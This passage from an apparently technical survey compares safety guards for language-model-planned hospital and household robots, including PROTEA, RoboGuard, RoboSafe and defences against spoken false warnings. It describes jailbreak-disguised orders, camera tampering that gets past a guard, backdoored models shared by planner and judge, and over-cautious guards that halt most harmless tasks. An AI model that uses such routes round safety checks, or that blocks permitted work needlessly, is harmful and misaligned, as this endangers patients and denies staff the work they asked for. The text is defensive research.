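PROTEA first removes objects that seem irrelevant to the plan. The judge then receives one step, the list of valid actions, the current state of the remaining objects and the steps so far, and decides whether the step is malicious. If it is not, another call to the language model predicts how the step will change the scene, and PROTEA stores the result. After a step puts the medicine in the box, the stored state should show that the medicine is there, so the judge may catch a later step that puts the box in the bin. If the judge flags a step as malicious, the robot halts and the planner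 must produce a new plan under additional constraints.

The judge doesn't receive the user's instruction. As with RoboGuard, this makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate the judge directly, but it also means it can't check whether the user asked for something to be thrown away. If the object filter keeps only the objects that the plan mentions, it may also leave out a patient who is in the robot's path.

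### Detection and false alarms

To test the method, Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset called HarmPlan. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand, such as damaging property or discarding important items, and inserted them into 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator. The harmful steps came together at the beginning or end of the plan in the easy cases, while at least five harmless steps separated them in the hard cases.

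Six language models each judged the plans in three ways: with the full PROTEA method, in a single pass over the whole plan and scene, and in a single pass with irrelevant objects removed. The results include precision and recall but not the false alarm rate, so the last column estimates it as recall × (1 − precision) / precision, assuming half of the plans were malicious.

| Judge | Method | Harmful plans detected (recall) | Precision | Estimated false alarm rate |
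|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Single look | 94.0% | 90.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | PROTEA | 92.4% | 80.7% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Single look | 85.5% | 96.3% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | PROTEA | 85.6% | 75.4% | 28% |
| Grok-3-mini | Single look | 95.5% | 92.9% | 7% |
| Grok-3-mini | PROTEA | 94.6% | 68.9% | 43% |

For these three models, judging a plan step by step detected no more harmful plans than judging it once, but it roughly doubled false alarms with GPT-4o-mini and raised them almost sixfold with Grok-3-mini and more than eightfold with GPT-OSS-120B. These ratios don't depend on the share of plans that are malicious. On a ward with twenty harmless errands a day, a false alarm rate of 22% would halt more than four of them.

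The judges often flagged steps that looked suspicious only in isolation, such as approaching a rubbish bin. They also flagged wasteful or repeated actions as harmful. These errors accumulate over a long plan, as a planner's errors do. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags one in fifty harmless steps will stop a harmless twenty-step plan about a third of the time.

The other three models instead missed many harmful plans. With a single look, Llama 3.3 70B detected 79% of them, Mixtral 8x22B 53% and Phi-4 51%, and all three did worst when the harmful steps were far apart. Removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and the full method raised it further. PROTEA therefore helps a model that misses harm spread across a long plan, but it can make a stronger model flag too many safe plans. Altaweel and colleagues recommend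 either a single look or PROTEA for the stronger models, but the single look did better in their results. All six models are now old, so a builder would have to repeat the comparison with a current one.

PROTEA is also slower and uses more computing than RoboGuard. In a sample of 18 plans, it made about 22 to 26 model calls per plan. The average time per plan ranged from 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini to more than three minutes with Grok-3-mini, and the fees were less than a cent per plan. A nurse might accept the shorter delay at the start of a delivery, but probably not the longer one, and the process has to start again if the plan is rejected.

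The tests did not include an adversary who studies the judge and adjusts the plan to get past it. The team also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, an arm mounted on a wheeled base, and the robot threw away a medicine container. That run shows the danger of such plans but doesn't measure how well PROTEA prevents them.

### How often both checks fail

The best judges missed about 5% of HarmPlan's harmful plans. Adding a second check with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) if the two checks' misses were independent, but would not help if both always missed the same plans.

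Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95,

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. Even a small correlation matters. When ρ is 0.1, both checks miss 0.73% of harmful plans, nearly three times as many as under independence. When ρ is 0.5, they miss 2.6%.

The planner is itself one of these checks, because it sometimes refuses a harmful order. A guard receives a harmful plan only when the planner fails to refuse, so it should be judged by the share of those plans it catches, which may be lower than its average. HarmPlan can't measure this share, because researchers wrote its harmful behaviours instead of collecting them from a planner's mistakes.

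General tests of language models give reason for concern, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

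These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and found that the graders overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. A robot's guard could easily fail in the same way, approving a dangerous plan because it would have proposed that plan itself.

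A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised "decision models" that apply written grading criteria. The language models also made nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. A hospital rule such as "keep corridors clear" could cause similar errors, because any judge has to guess whether a two-minute stop counts as blocking the corridor.

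Huang and colleagues argue that separating the planner from the safety judge reduces correlated errors. They cite RoboGuard as one example because it keeps its safety context away from hostile user input. This separation removes one shared cause of error, but it doesn't help when both models misinterpret the scene or the rule in the same way. If GPT-4o interprets a room for both the planner and the guard, it may well make the same mistake in both roles.

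Even if the two checks' errors are only weakly correlated on ordinary orders, they give little security, because an attacker needs only one order or scene that gets past both. Builders therefore need judges that make different mistakes, and need to limit how many of them a single outsider can influence.

### What the planner and the guard share

| Shared part | How one ordinary fault can defeat both | What an attacker gains | A way to separate them |
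|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Both misunderstand the same hazard | Input that misleads the planner may also mislead the guard | Use a different family, or a check without a language model |
| Supplier | A faulty update changes both at once | One compromised supplier can reach both | Use two suppliers and test updates separately |
| World model | A missing person is absent from both the plan and the safety check | One false entry affects both | Record provenance and give the guard some data of its own |
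| Camera | Glare hides the same obstacle from both | One misleading object is enough | Add a different kind of sensor |

In the RoboGuard trials, the planner and the guard used the same OpenAI model and the same world model. Suppose the camera software labels a patient on the floor of room 2 as a pile of laundry, and the planner sends the trolley through that room to save time. The root-of-trust model receives the same label, so it doesn't generate the rule G ¬room2, which would keep the trolley out, and the automaton approves the plan. The plan satisfies every formula and the theorem still holds, but the trolley drives towards the patient. Poor light could cause this error. Someone could also cause it deliberately by interfering with what the camera sees, without getting any text past the barrier around the root-of-trust model.

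PROTEA has the same weakness, because its judge also relies on a description of the scene. In HarmPlan, a simulator supplied that description, so the detection rates don't account for camera errors. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is a "trusted LLM". This assumption is especially important when the planner may contain a hidden trigger, because the trigger could also affect the judge if a hospital downloaded one tampered model and used it for both planning and judging. Using a judge from another supplier makes this less likely, although the two models may still have learned from some of the same data.

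Separation reduces availability, because a robot that needs approval from models at two companies must wait or stop if either service fails. A hospital could run the guard on its own computers, but strict data rules would then limit it to open-weight models, some of which were the weakest judges in the PROTEA tests.

### Checks that don't use a language model

A builder can check some rules without a language model. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 proposes plans, and a conventional validator rejects any that break the puzzle's rules or fail to reach the goal, however often GPT-4 gets them wrong.

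RoboGuard's automaton works in much the same way, but a language model writes its formulas. For the few rules that never change, engineers could write and test the formulas themselves. A hospital could permanently bar the robot from the operating theatres, for example, and leave the root-of-trust model to judge questions that depend on the scene, such as whether a corridor is too crowded for the trolley. The fixed formula would still apply if both language models failed, as long as the robot knew where it was.

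*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* warns that such a check blocks only the violations its model can predict. If the model assumes the robot always stops within 30 centimetres, an approved movement can be dangerous on a wet floor.

In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for several layers of protection that take account of context. These layers protect best when they depend on different information. For example, a laser scanner that is mounted low enough and can stop the wheels directly will detect an obstacle in room 2 even when the camera software has labelled the patient as laundry. The scanner can't identify the patient, but it only has to detect that something is in the way.

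## Six guards on one simulated household robot: protection, false alarms and delay

RoboGuard and PROTEA were tested on different robots with different orders, so their results cannot be compared directly. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested six guards on the same simulated robot with the same tasks. Every guard reduced the harm from hostile orders, but none made the robot better at its ordinary tasks. The guard that protected best also stopped nearly all the harmless tasks.

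### One robot, six guards

The robot works in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, and has 17 skills, such as picking up an object or pouring a liquid. Its planner is either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. The tasks come from SafeAgentBench, a household benchmark. The robot should carry out 300 of them, and the other 300 would cause harm in one of ten ways, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. Wang and colleagues disguised the harmful orders with five known jailbreak methods. The simulated attacker can reword an order but can't tamper with the robot's software or move anything in the room.

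A guard can step in at three points. A perception-stage guard checks the order before the planner starts, a planning-stage guard checks the finished plan, and a control-stage guard checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

Llama Guard 3 Vision is a general filter that Meta trained to recognise harmful content in conversations with chatbots. EMBGuard is a small model trained to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous in a pictured scene. Wang and colleagues ran both models at the perception and planning stages, with and without the robot's camera image.

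MADRA works at the perception stage. Several copies of a language model debate whether the order is safe while another model scores their arguments, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. RoboGuard checks the finished plan against logical formulas. In this comparison, a rejected plan went back to the planner for another attempt.

The other two guards work at the control stage. AgentSpec applies rules that people wrote in advance. For example, one rule stops the robot from pouring anything onto a target that isn't on a list of things allowed to get wet. RoboSafe has a language model write short programs to check each action, using stored examples as a guide. It can also require a follow-up action, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on.

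### What each guard stopped

The bypass rate is the share of hostile orders on which the guard never intervened. The hazard rate is the share that ended in the harmful outcome, and it is usually lower because the planner may refuse or fail by itself. The table gives results for the versions without camera images, and the last column shows the guard's computing time per harmless task.

| Guard and stage | Bypass rate | Hazard rate | False alarm rate | Safe tasks completed | Guard's delay |
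|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | – |
| Llama Guard, perception | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | 59.2%* | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard, planning | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, perception | 33.1% | 19.7% | 18.1%* | – | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, planning | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | under 1 s |
| MADRA, perception | 22.1% | 13.4% | 5.7%* | – | 9.7 s |
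| RoboGuard, planning | 82.1% | 23.9% | 3.3%* | – | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec, control | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 0.0 s |
| RoboSafe, control | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 22.8 s |

The planner was GPT-4o, except that an asterisk marks a result with DeepSeek-V3.2, which completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard.

RoboSafe had by far the lowest hazard rate, but it barely distinguished hostile orders from harmless ones, intervening on 93% of hostile orders and 91% of harmless ones. Halting 88% of tasks at random, regardless of the order, would have lowered the hazard rate just as much and left about 8% of safe tasks completed, compared with 11% under RoboSafe. With DeepSeek, RoboSafe intervened less often but distinguished the orders no better, intervening on 77% of hostile orders and 75% of harmless ones.

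AgentSpec is close to the opposite extreme. It lowered the robot's task completion rate by only one percentage point and added no measurable delay, but three-quarters of the hazards still occurred.

Replanning can't fully explain why RoboGuard has a high bypass rate but only a moderate hazard rate, although Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to it. A bypass means that the guard never intervened, so replanning can't have helped in those cases. Even if every intervention had prevented a hazard, the hazard rate would have fallen only to 29.8%, but it fell to 23.9%. With DeepSeek the unexplained gap is about 11 points. Something else in the RoboGuard set-up probably changed the plans, perhaps the format in which the planner had to write them.

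MADRA's bypass rate depended heavily on the models used, rising from 22% with GPT-4o to 48% with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks differed, since some methods adapt the wording to the planner. But MADRA also missed far more of the attacks with fixed wording, while Llama Guard's results on those hardly changed. A more likely cause is that the debating models changed along with the planner. If so, MADRA's false alarm rate with GPT-4o may also differ from the 5.7% in the table.

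### Why camera images made the guards more lenient

Adding the camera image to the guard's input raised the bypass rate of both Llama Guard and EMBGuard, at both stages and with both planners. At the planning stage, EMBGuard's bypass rate rose from 38% to 66%. The image also lowered false alarms, from 31% to 19% for EMBGuard and from 22% to 12% for Llama Guard, so the robot completed about five percentage points more of its safe tasks.

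Wang and colleagues suggest that the picture weakens the effect of warning signs in the text. Most of what the camera shows is an ordinary kitchen or living room, which pushes the guard towards answering "safe" whatever the order is. That would explain why the two error rates moved in opposite directions. The guards became less likely to flag any order, safe or unsafe, and EMBGuard also became worse at telling the two apart.

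This finding may not hold for every hazard. In SafeAgentBench, the danger is often clear from the order itself, such as pouring water on a laptop, so a picture adds little. EMBGuard was designed for dangers that depend on the surroundings. In one of its examples, watering a plant is dangerous only because a power strip lies beneath it, which a guard can't tell from the words "water the plant" alone. Removing the camera image to catch more hostile orders might therefore make a guard miss more accidents.

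### Why late checks act late

A perception-stage guard can reject an order almost at once. When Llama Guard stopped an attack at this stage, the episode took 2% to 6% of the time it would have taken without a guard. When it stopped an attack at the planning stage, the figure was 30% to 88%, because the guard had to wait for the planner to finish.

Control-stage guards intervene even later. AgentSpec's rules take almost no time to run, but the episodes it stopped lasted 51% to 115% as long as unguarded ones, because the robot plans the task and carries out part of it before reaching the forbidden action. It may already be holding the full mug over the laptop, and stopping there can also be hazardous.

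The later checks have better information in return. *RoboSafe* (2025) points out that whether it is safe to switch on a microwave depends on what is inside. The order may not mention the fork that the robot put there two steps earlier. But more detail can mislead a guard. Llama Guard's false alarm rate was eight times higher at the planning stage than at the perception stage. Wang and colleagues think this is because a detailed plan contains verbs that look dangerous out of context.

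The study's overall measure of speed divides the average time per safe task with a guard by the time without one. It includes tasks that the guard cut short, so a guard can look fast by blocking harmless orders. EMBGuard at the perception stage scored 0.96, nominally faster than no guard, but it blocked nearly a fifth of harmless orders with DeepSeek. RoboSafe scored 4.45 even though it ended most tasks early.

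### One attack in a thousand orders

Half the orders in the comparison were hostile, but a real robot would receive far fewer. Suppose one order in 1,000 is an attack. With a 2.68% false alarm rate and a 40% bypass rate, Llama Guard at the perception stage wrongly blocks

999 × 0.0268 ≈ 27 harmless orders

and stops 0.6 attacks on average. Only about 2% of its alarms are real. RoboSafe, with its 91% false alarm rate, wrongly blocks about 909 harmless orders and stops 0.93 attacks.

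For a hospital robot that receives twenty orders a day, a thousand orders take fifty days. Llama Guard would wrongly block one order about every two days, which staff could probably live with. RoboSafe would block eighteen of the twenty every day. (Llama Guard's rate rests on about eight false alarms in 300 tasks, so the true figure could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.)

Some of the attacks that a guard stops would have failed anyway, so prevented hazards are a more useful measure than stopped attacks. In the example, Llama Guard lowers the expected number of hazards per thousand orders by 0.276, from 0.477 to 0.201. It blocks about 97 harmless orders for each hazard it prevents. The ratio is about 275 for AgentSpec, 1,100 for EMBGuard at the planning stage and 2,200 for RoboSafe.

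These ratios are how many times as bad as a blocked order a hazard must be for the guard to be worth having. Injuring a patient is surely more than 97 times as bad as delivering a water jug late. Replacing Llama Guard with RoboSafe would be much harder to justify, since it would block more than 6,000 additional orders for each additional hazard prevented.

The share of a guard's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Half of Llama Guard's alarms would be real if about one order in 23 were hostile, which might happen if people in a public place enjoy teasing the robot. For RoboSafe to reach the same share, half of all orders would have to be hostile. The calculation leaves out any accidents that a guard prevents when nobody is attacking, because Wang and colleagues did not measure those.

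### The designers' own results

Three of the guards did much better in their designers' tests.

| Guard | Harm without and with guard, designers | The same, comparison | Safe tasks completed without and with guard, designers | The same, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe | 84.1% → 4.8% | 47.7% → 5.8% | 96.2% → 89.0% | 64.8% → 11.3% |
| AgentSpec | up to 78.6%, by type of hazard → 0% | 47.7% → 35.6% | 58.6% → 54.3% | 64.8% → 63.8% |
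| RoboGuard | 92.3% → 2.3% | 47.7% → 23.9% | 100% → 100% | – |

RoboSafe's designers used the same benchmark and the same planner, GPT-4o, so the gap in completed tasks is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues blame over-sensitive checks written by the language model. RoboSafe's designers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the checks and found that other models did worse, so the choice of model may matter a lot. The reported delays also differ. *RoboSafe* gives 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action, against 0.13 without the guard. That seems too fast for a system that consults a vision-language model before every action, so the figure may leave out the model's response time.

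AgentSpec's perfect score is easier to understand, because *AgentSpec* (2025) based its rules on the descriptions of risks in SafeAgentBench and then tested them on that benchmark. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous tasks, and the rule about pouring alone prevented 96. Such rules stop the dangers their writers expected. When RoboSafe's designers tested AgentSpec as a rival, 66% of hazardous plans still succeeded, making them the second outside team to find its protection weak.

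Having a language model write the rules saves work, but some rules are too strict and others too lax. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on a hot stove.

RoboGuard's weaker result has several plausible causes. One is that its three rules don't clearly forbid an order to pour water on a laptop. Ravichandran and colleagues told it to respect people's privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

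The setting was also different. Many of the harmful orders in their tests concerned where the robot drives, and formulas about permitted places work well for such orders. In a kitchen, the danger more often comes from combining two objects that are harmless on their own.

The two teams also measured attack success differently. Ravichandran and colleagues report the share of attempted attacks that succeeded, and their baseline was a planner that the strongest attack defeated 92% of the time. The comparison required the harmful outcome to occur in the simulator, which happened in only 48% of cases without a guard. The original tests have no equivalent of the 82% bypass rate.

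RoboGuard's protection also depends on its settings. In one test by its designers, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. That rose to 12.8% when the language model wrote its formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when its output was also more random. The claim that RoboGuard doesn't hinder safe tasks rests on ten such tasks, and success on all ten is compatible with a true false alarm rate as high as 26%.

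Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) found that their guard, MADRA, rejected 92% of unsafe orders while the robot completed 73% of safe ones. With a plain safety prompt instead, the robot rejected 85% of unsafe orders but completed only 32% of safe ones. They also wrote 400 harmless orders that resemble dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl, rather than a metal one, in the microwave. These test whether a guard understands the danger or merely reacts to words like "microwave".

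### Whether more protection must mean more false alarms

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that protection and usability are "inherently coupled" by how readily a guard intervenes. Llama Guard had fewer bypasses, fewer hazards and far fewer false alarms at the perception stage than at the planning stage. Because moving the guard improved all three, at least some of the trade-off comes from poor design choices.

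The link between protection, false alarms and delay is clearer when a builder adjusts a single guard. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from recorded runs how often a robot moves from one situation to another, such as from "stove on, robot in the kitchen" to "stove on, robot elsewhere". From these frequencies it calculates the probability that the rest of the task will stay safe, and steps in when this falls below a threshold.

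Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. When the monitor stopped the robot at any probability below 0.9, only 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but only 10.4% completed the task. With a threshold of 0.3, 29.2% of runs were unsafe and 49.0% completed the task. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9 gave intermediate results, and no setting achieved both a low rate of unsafe runs and a high rate of task completion.

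However, the monitor's response to an alarm made a large difference. With the threshold back at 0.9, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues had the monitor warn the planner and request a better action instead of stopping the robot. Unsafe runs fell to 14.1%, and 47.7% of runs completed the task. This approach produced half as many unsafe runs as stopping the robot at a threshold of 0.3, with almost the same number of completed tasks.

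Such a warning has to be accurate. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) told planners what was dangerous in a scene and why. The planners chose the right precaution 90% of the time when both the danger and the reason were correct, and 28% when both were wrong.

Special training can also make a guard less cautious. Choi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, judged 83% of harmless scenes to be risky. They built EMBGuard from models with two and four billion parameters and trained it on about 15,000 pairs of pictures and actions, nearly half of them harmless. In some pairs, the picture shows a hazard but the action avoids it, for example by moving a power strip away before watering a plant. EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms than the large general models and took 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per check.

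On photographs of real scenes, the larger EMBGuard was no more accurate than a guard that always raised the alarm. It was right in 54.3% of 329 scenes, while constant alarms would have been right in 54.4%, because 179 of the scenes were risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 58.4%, and people were right in about 86% of a smaller sample. EMBGuard did better on artificial pictures resembling its training data, with 71.2% correct against 63.8% for constant alarms. The training did reduce false alarms, but on real photographs it apparently also made EMBGuard miss more dangers. In the six-guard comparison, EMBGuard still blocked far more harmless orders than Llama Guard did at the perception stage.

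Results from a newer guard suggest that judgement can improve as well. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlanGuard* that Llama Guard and EMBGuard miss dangers that arise between steps, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside it. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on about 13,700 complete plans, many from pairs of tasks that differ only in the detail that creates the danger. In a test where half the plans were safe and none involved deliberate attacks, the model classified 87% correctly. Even this accuracy would be a problem on a ward. If the model errs equally often on safe and unsafe plans, it would wrongly block about 128 of every 1,000 harmless orders.

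With a given guard, a builder usually has to accept more false alarms to get more protection, but a better guard or a better response to an alarm can improve both.

### The age of the planners

GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) are well behind current models, but newer planners still need guards. In November 2026 tests by Chang and colleagues, which included GPT-6 Astra, planners caused harm in about 40% of dangerous household episodes. They refused more than half of the orders involving electrical hazards but only 6.7% of those involving poisoning, such as placing a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. Of the safe refusals, 88% came before the arm moved, as early as a perception-stage guard would have acted.

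A newer planner would change the value of each guard. RoboSafe, MADRA and RoboGuard all rely on general language models, so a builder could upgrade the guard along with the planner and might get fewer missed hazards and false alarms. Llama Guard at the perception stage checks the order before the planner acts. If a better planner allowed only a tenth as many hazards, Llama Guard would still block 27 harmless orders in a thousand, and the number blocked for each hazard prevented would rise from about 97 to nearly 1,000.

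## False safety warnings: when readiness to stop lets a stranger halt the robot

The guards in the six-guard comparison stopped many harmless tasks by mistake. A stranger can also cause a needless stop on purpose. A robot should take account of warnings from people nearby, because they may have seen something its sensors missed. But if it stops for every spoken warning, anyone within earshot can stop it by inventing one. A builder can tell the planner to distrust what it hears, but then the robot may keep driving when a visitor warns that a patient has fallen around the corner.

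An invented warning can lead the planner to stop the robot, which is a permitted action and a reasonable response to a reported hazard. A guard that checks for harmful plans therefore won't block the plan to stop.

### What a needless stop costs

The attacker's target here is availability, which engineers usually express as

*A* = *U* / (*U* + *D*),

where *U* is the mean working time between stops and *D* is the mean time the robot needs to get going again. Suppose a false warning halts the robot after every hour of work and a member of staff takes ten minutes to restart it. Then *A* is 60/70, or about 86%. If the robot instead checks its surroundings and resumes by itself after ten seconds, *A* rises to 99.7%.

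The builder controls *D*, but the attacker influences *U*, so quick recovery reduces the lost working time without eliminating it. With a false warning after every minute of work, the robot that resumes by itself works 86% of the time, and the one that waits for staff works 9% of the time.

### Four models under seven prompts

In April 2026, researchers tested how four models handle this conflict as planners: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model received a picture from a household robot's viewpoint and the text of a false safety warning, then chose one of about 25 actions, such as picking up an object, stopping or alerting a person. The warning arrived as audio from an unknown speaker, as audio from a verified operator, or within the operator's own text. The experiment tested only these decisions, without a physical robot.

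The researchers compared an ordinary household-assistant prompt with six defensive prompts. The table shows the results for the most effective warnings, averaged over the four models. "Disrupted" includes stops, needless alerts to a person, and turns in which the robot only acknowledged the warning or waited.

| What the prompt tells the planner | Stopped | Disrupted in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no defence | 67.6% | 72% |
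| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 70% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 50% |
| Slow down and alert the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42% |
| Distrust everything from the microphone | 11.7% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 41% |

The voice rule did worst among the defences, which is unsurprising because the planner receives a transcript and can't compare the speaker's voice with the operator's. The two strongest prompts cut stops by more than 80%, but their effect varied between models. Under the three-warnings rule, Gemini 3 Flash never stopped and InternVL3.5 stopped in 30% of trials. That rule could also make the robot ignore a real warning, since a person who sees an accident may shout only once.

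Weakening the model's safety training does not solve the problem either. A version of Qwen3-VL with that training largely removed stopped about as often as the original (14.5% of all trials against 13.8%). It also did worse without any attack, and under most of the prompts 65% to 95% of those trials were disrupted.

### Fewer stops, but little more work done

When prompted to distrust the microphone, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%. In 88%, it used its turn to say that it had noted the warning and would not act on it, instead of continuing its task. A builder who counted only stops would think this defence had worked. The problem was less severe on average, but the two strongest prompts still reduced disruption only from 72% to 41%.

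But the 98% figure overstates the attacker's effect. The researchers put the net effect of the false warnings at 31.5 percentage points, which implies that this model was disrupted in about two-thirds of trials with no false warning. They also write that it acknowledged messages in only 5% to 25% of such trials, which is hard to reconcile with the implied rate. If the two-thirds figure is right, the defensive prompt itself caused most of the disruption.

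The measure also counts some sensible behaviour as disruption, such as alerting the operator, which the slow-down prompt orders the planner to do. A single acknowledgement may delay the robot by a few seconds and a full stop by ten minutes. In four-turn conversations with the distrust prompt, between 31% and 79% of the turns with a false warning were still disrupted, depending on the model. So the problem didn't disappear immediately, but nobody measured how much working time a robot would lose.

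### What happened to genuine warnings

Under the same distrust prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%.

The trials used only pictures and text, with no real fire or injured person. The prompt told the planner not to act on any warning from the microphone, so a planner that ignored a true report was following instructions. The low percentages therefore don't show that the models had lost the ability to recognise danger. They also provide little evidence of how a planner would respond to a fire in plain view of the camera. Without any defence, the models stopped for only 10% to 40% of all the warnings tested, depending on the model. No hospital should accept either rate, but the fall to below 7% is a smaller change than it sounds.

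The underlying problem doesn't depend on these four models, which are all well behind the current ones. If a true warning and a false one give the planner exactly the same input, then

P(stop | true warning) = P(stop | false warning).

Changing the prompt can raise or lower both probabilities together, but it can't separate them. A better model may be able to separate them when a false warning doesn't fit the image or the robot's recent history. Without such a clue, even a better model can't, and the robot needs additional information or a less disruptive response than a full stop.

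### How much belief a stop requires

The robot doesn't have to decide whether a warning is true. As with CATWAY's loss matrix, it can weigh the probability against the cost of each error. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 and ignoring a real warning costs 200. Suppose also that slowing down costs 0.1 if the warning is false, and prevents 80% of the harm if it is true. With *p* as the probability that the warning is true, the expected losses are

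ignore: 200*p*

slow down: 0.1(1 − *p*) + 40*p*

stop: 1 − *p*.

The robot should ignore the warning if *p* is below about 0.06%, slow down if it is between 0.06% and 2.2%, and stop if it is higher. If it couldn't slow down, it would have to stop whenever *p* exceeded 0.5%. Slowing down disrupts work less than stopping, so having that option lets the robot respond to less credible warnings and stop for fewer warnings overall.

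An attacker can exploit a fixed rule like this, because every false warning lowers the true value of *p*. If the robot learns that most warnings are false, it will eventually ignore a real one. Staff who receive its needless alerts may do the same, as the reviewers of software commands did after seeing too many requests.

The calculation also assumes that stopping is harmless. If stopping halfway through lifting a patient causes a loss of 50, whether or not the warning is true, slowing down is always better, because its expected loss never exceeds 40.

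### An empty cart, a hot pan and a patient

Stopping a robot can leave it in an unsafe state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the three kinds of stop that engineers distinguish. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Cutting the power may release a load or topple the robot, so the right kind of stop depends on what the robot is doing.

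An empty cart is the easy case because, if its brakes hold without power, any of the three will do. The remaining hazard is where it stops, so it should be able to roll aside after checking that the way is clear. Slowing down is often enough at first. A cart that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s but only 12.5 cm from half that speed, so a slowed cart can check its surroundings and still stop in a short distance if the warning proves true.

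If a robot is carrying a hot pan, an abrupt stop can throw the contents at the person the stop was meant to protect. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) tests a controller that treats the liquid as a swinging pendulum. Twenty times a second, it calculates the quickest stop that keeps the liquid's surface within a chosen tilt. In tests with a real arm carrying water in a cylinder 80 mm wide, a fast stop that ignored the liquid took 0.72 seconds and tilted the surface by 26.4 degrees, while one that allowed for it took 0.99 seconds and tilted the surface by 5.0 degrees. The water rises at the cylinder's edge by 40 mm times the tangent of the tilt, or about 20 mm in the first stop and 3.5 mm in the second. If the cylinder were filled to 1 cm below the rim, only the first stop would spill water.

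The gentler stop needs more room. The arm was moving at about 0.5 m/s, so if it slowed evenly it would travel about 24 cm instead of 18 cm. If someone's hand is 20 cm away, the builder has to choose between hitting the hand and causing a spill. At another point in the same movement this conflict didn't arise, because the gentler stop was just as quick and still reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees. However, the controller needs the container's size, and its calculations rely on the arm being free to move in any direction while it stops.

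A robot that stops while holding a hot pan still has to deal with the pan. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) that cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done, so a robot that gives up on a delivery still has to put the load somewhere safe. They call the desired outcome "safe non-completion", meaning that the task fails but nobody gets hurt. The robot also has to know when to take care, and a camera may not be enough for that, because a hot glass can look just like a cold one.

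A robot supporting a patient may need power and active control to be safe. *A Dual-Motor Actuator for Ceiling Robots* (2024) describes a ceiling lift that detected a simulated fall, used a brake and a motor to stop it, then raised the person to the height where the fall had begun and kept holding them. If such a lift only cut its power, the person's safety would depend entirely on the brake. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* lists power failure among the causes of falls in robots worn on the legs, and notes that their users are less able to recover their balance than healthy people. Some of these robots therefore have a "graceful collapse" feature that lowers the risk of injury when the power fails.

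Even a powered hold can be the wrong response if the patient is halfway between a bed and a chair. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within their safety rules, lists gentler options. The robot can slow down, continue the current action only until it reaches a safe intermediate position, such as one with the patient back in a supported posture, or ask a qualified person to take over. The proposal also allows an immediate power cut in any state if the system breaches a hard safety limit. For a robot holding a patient, cutting power is acceptable only if the mechanism can bear the patient's weight without it.

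| Situation | Danger of an abrupt halt | Better response to an unverified warning | When to halt anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cart | Blocks a corridor or exit | Slow down and look, then stop or move aside | Whenever someone may be in its path |
| Arm holding a hot pan | Spills on someone nearby | Slow within the liquid's limits, then set the pan down | When a collision would be worse than a spill |
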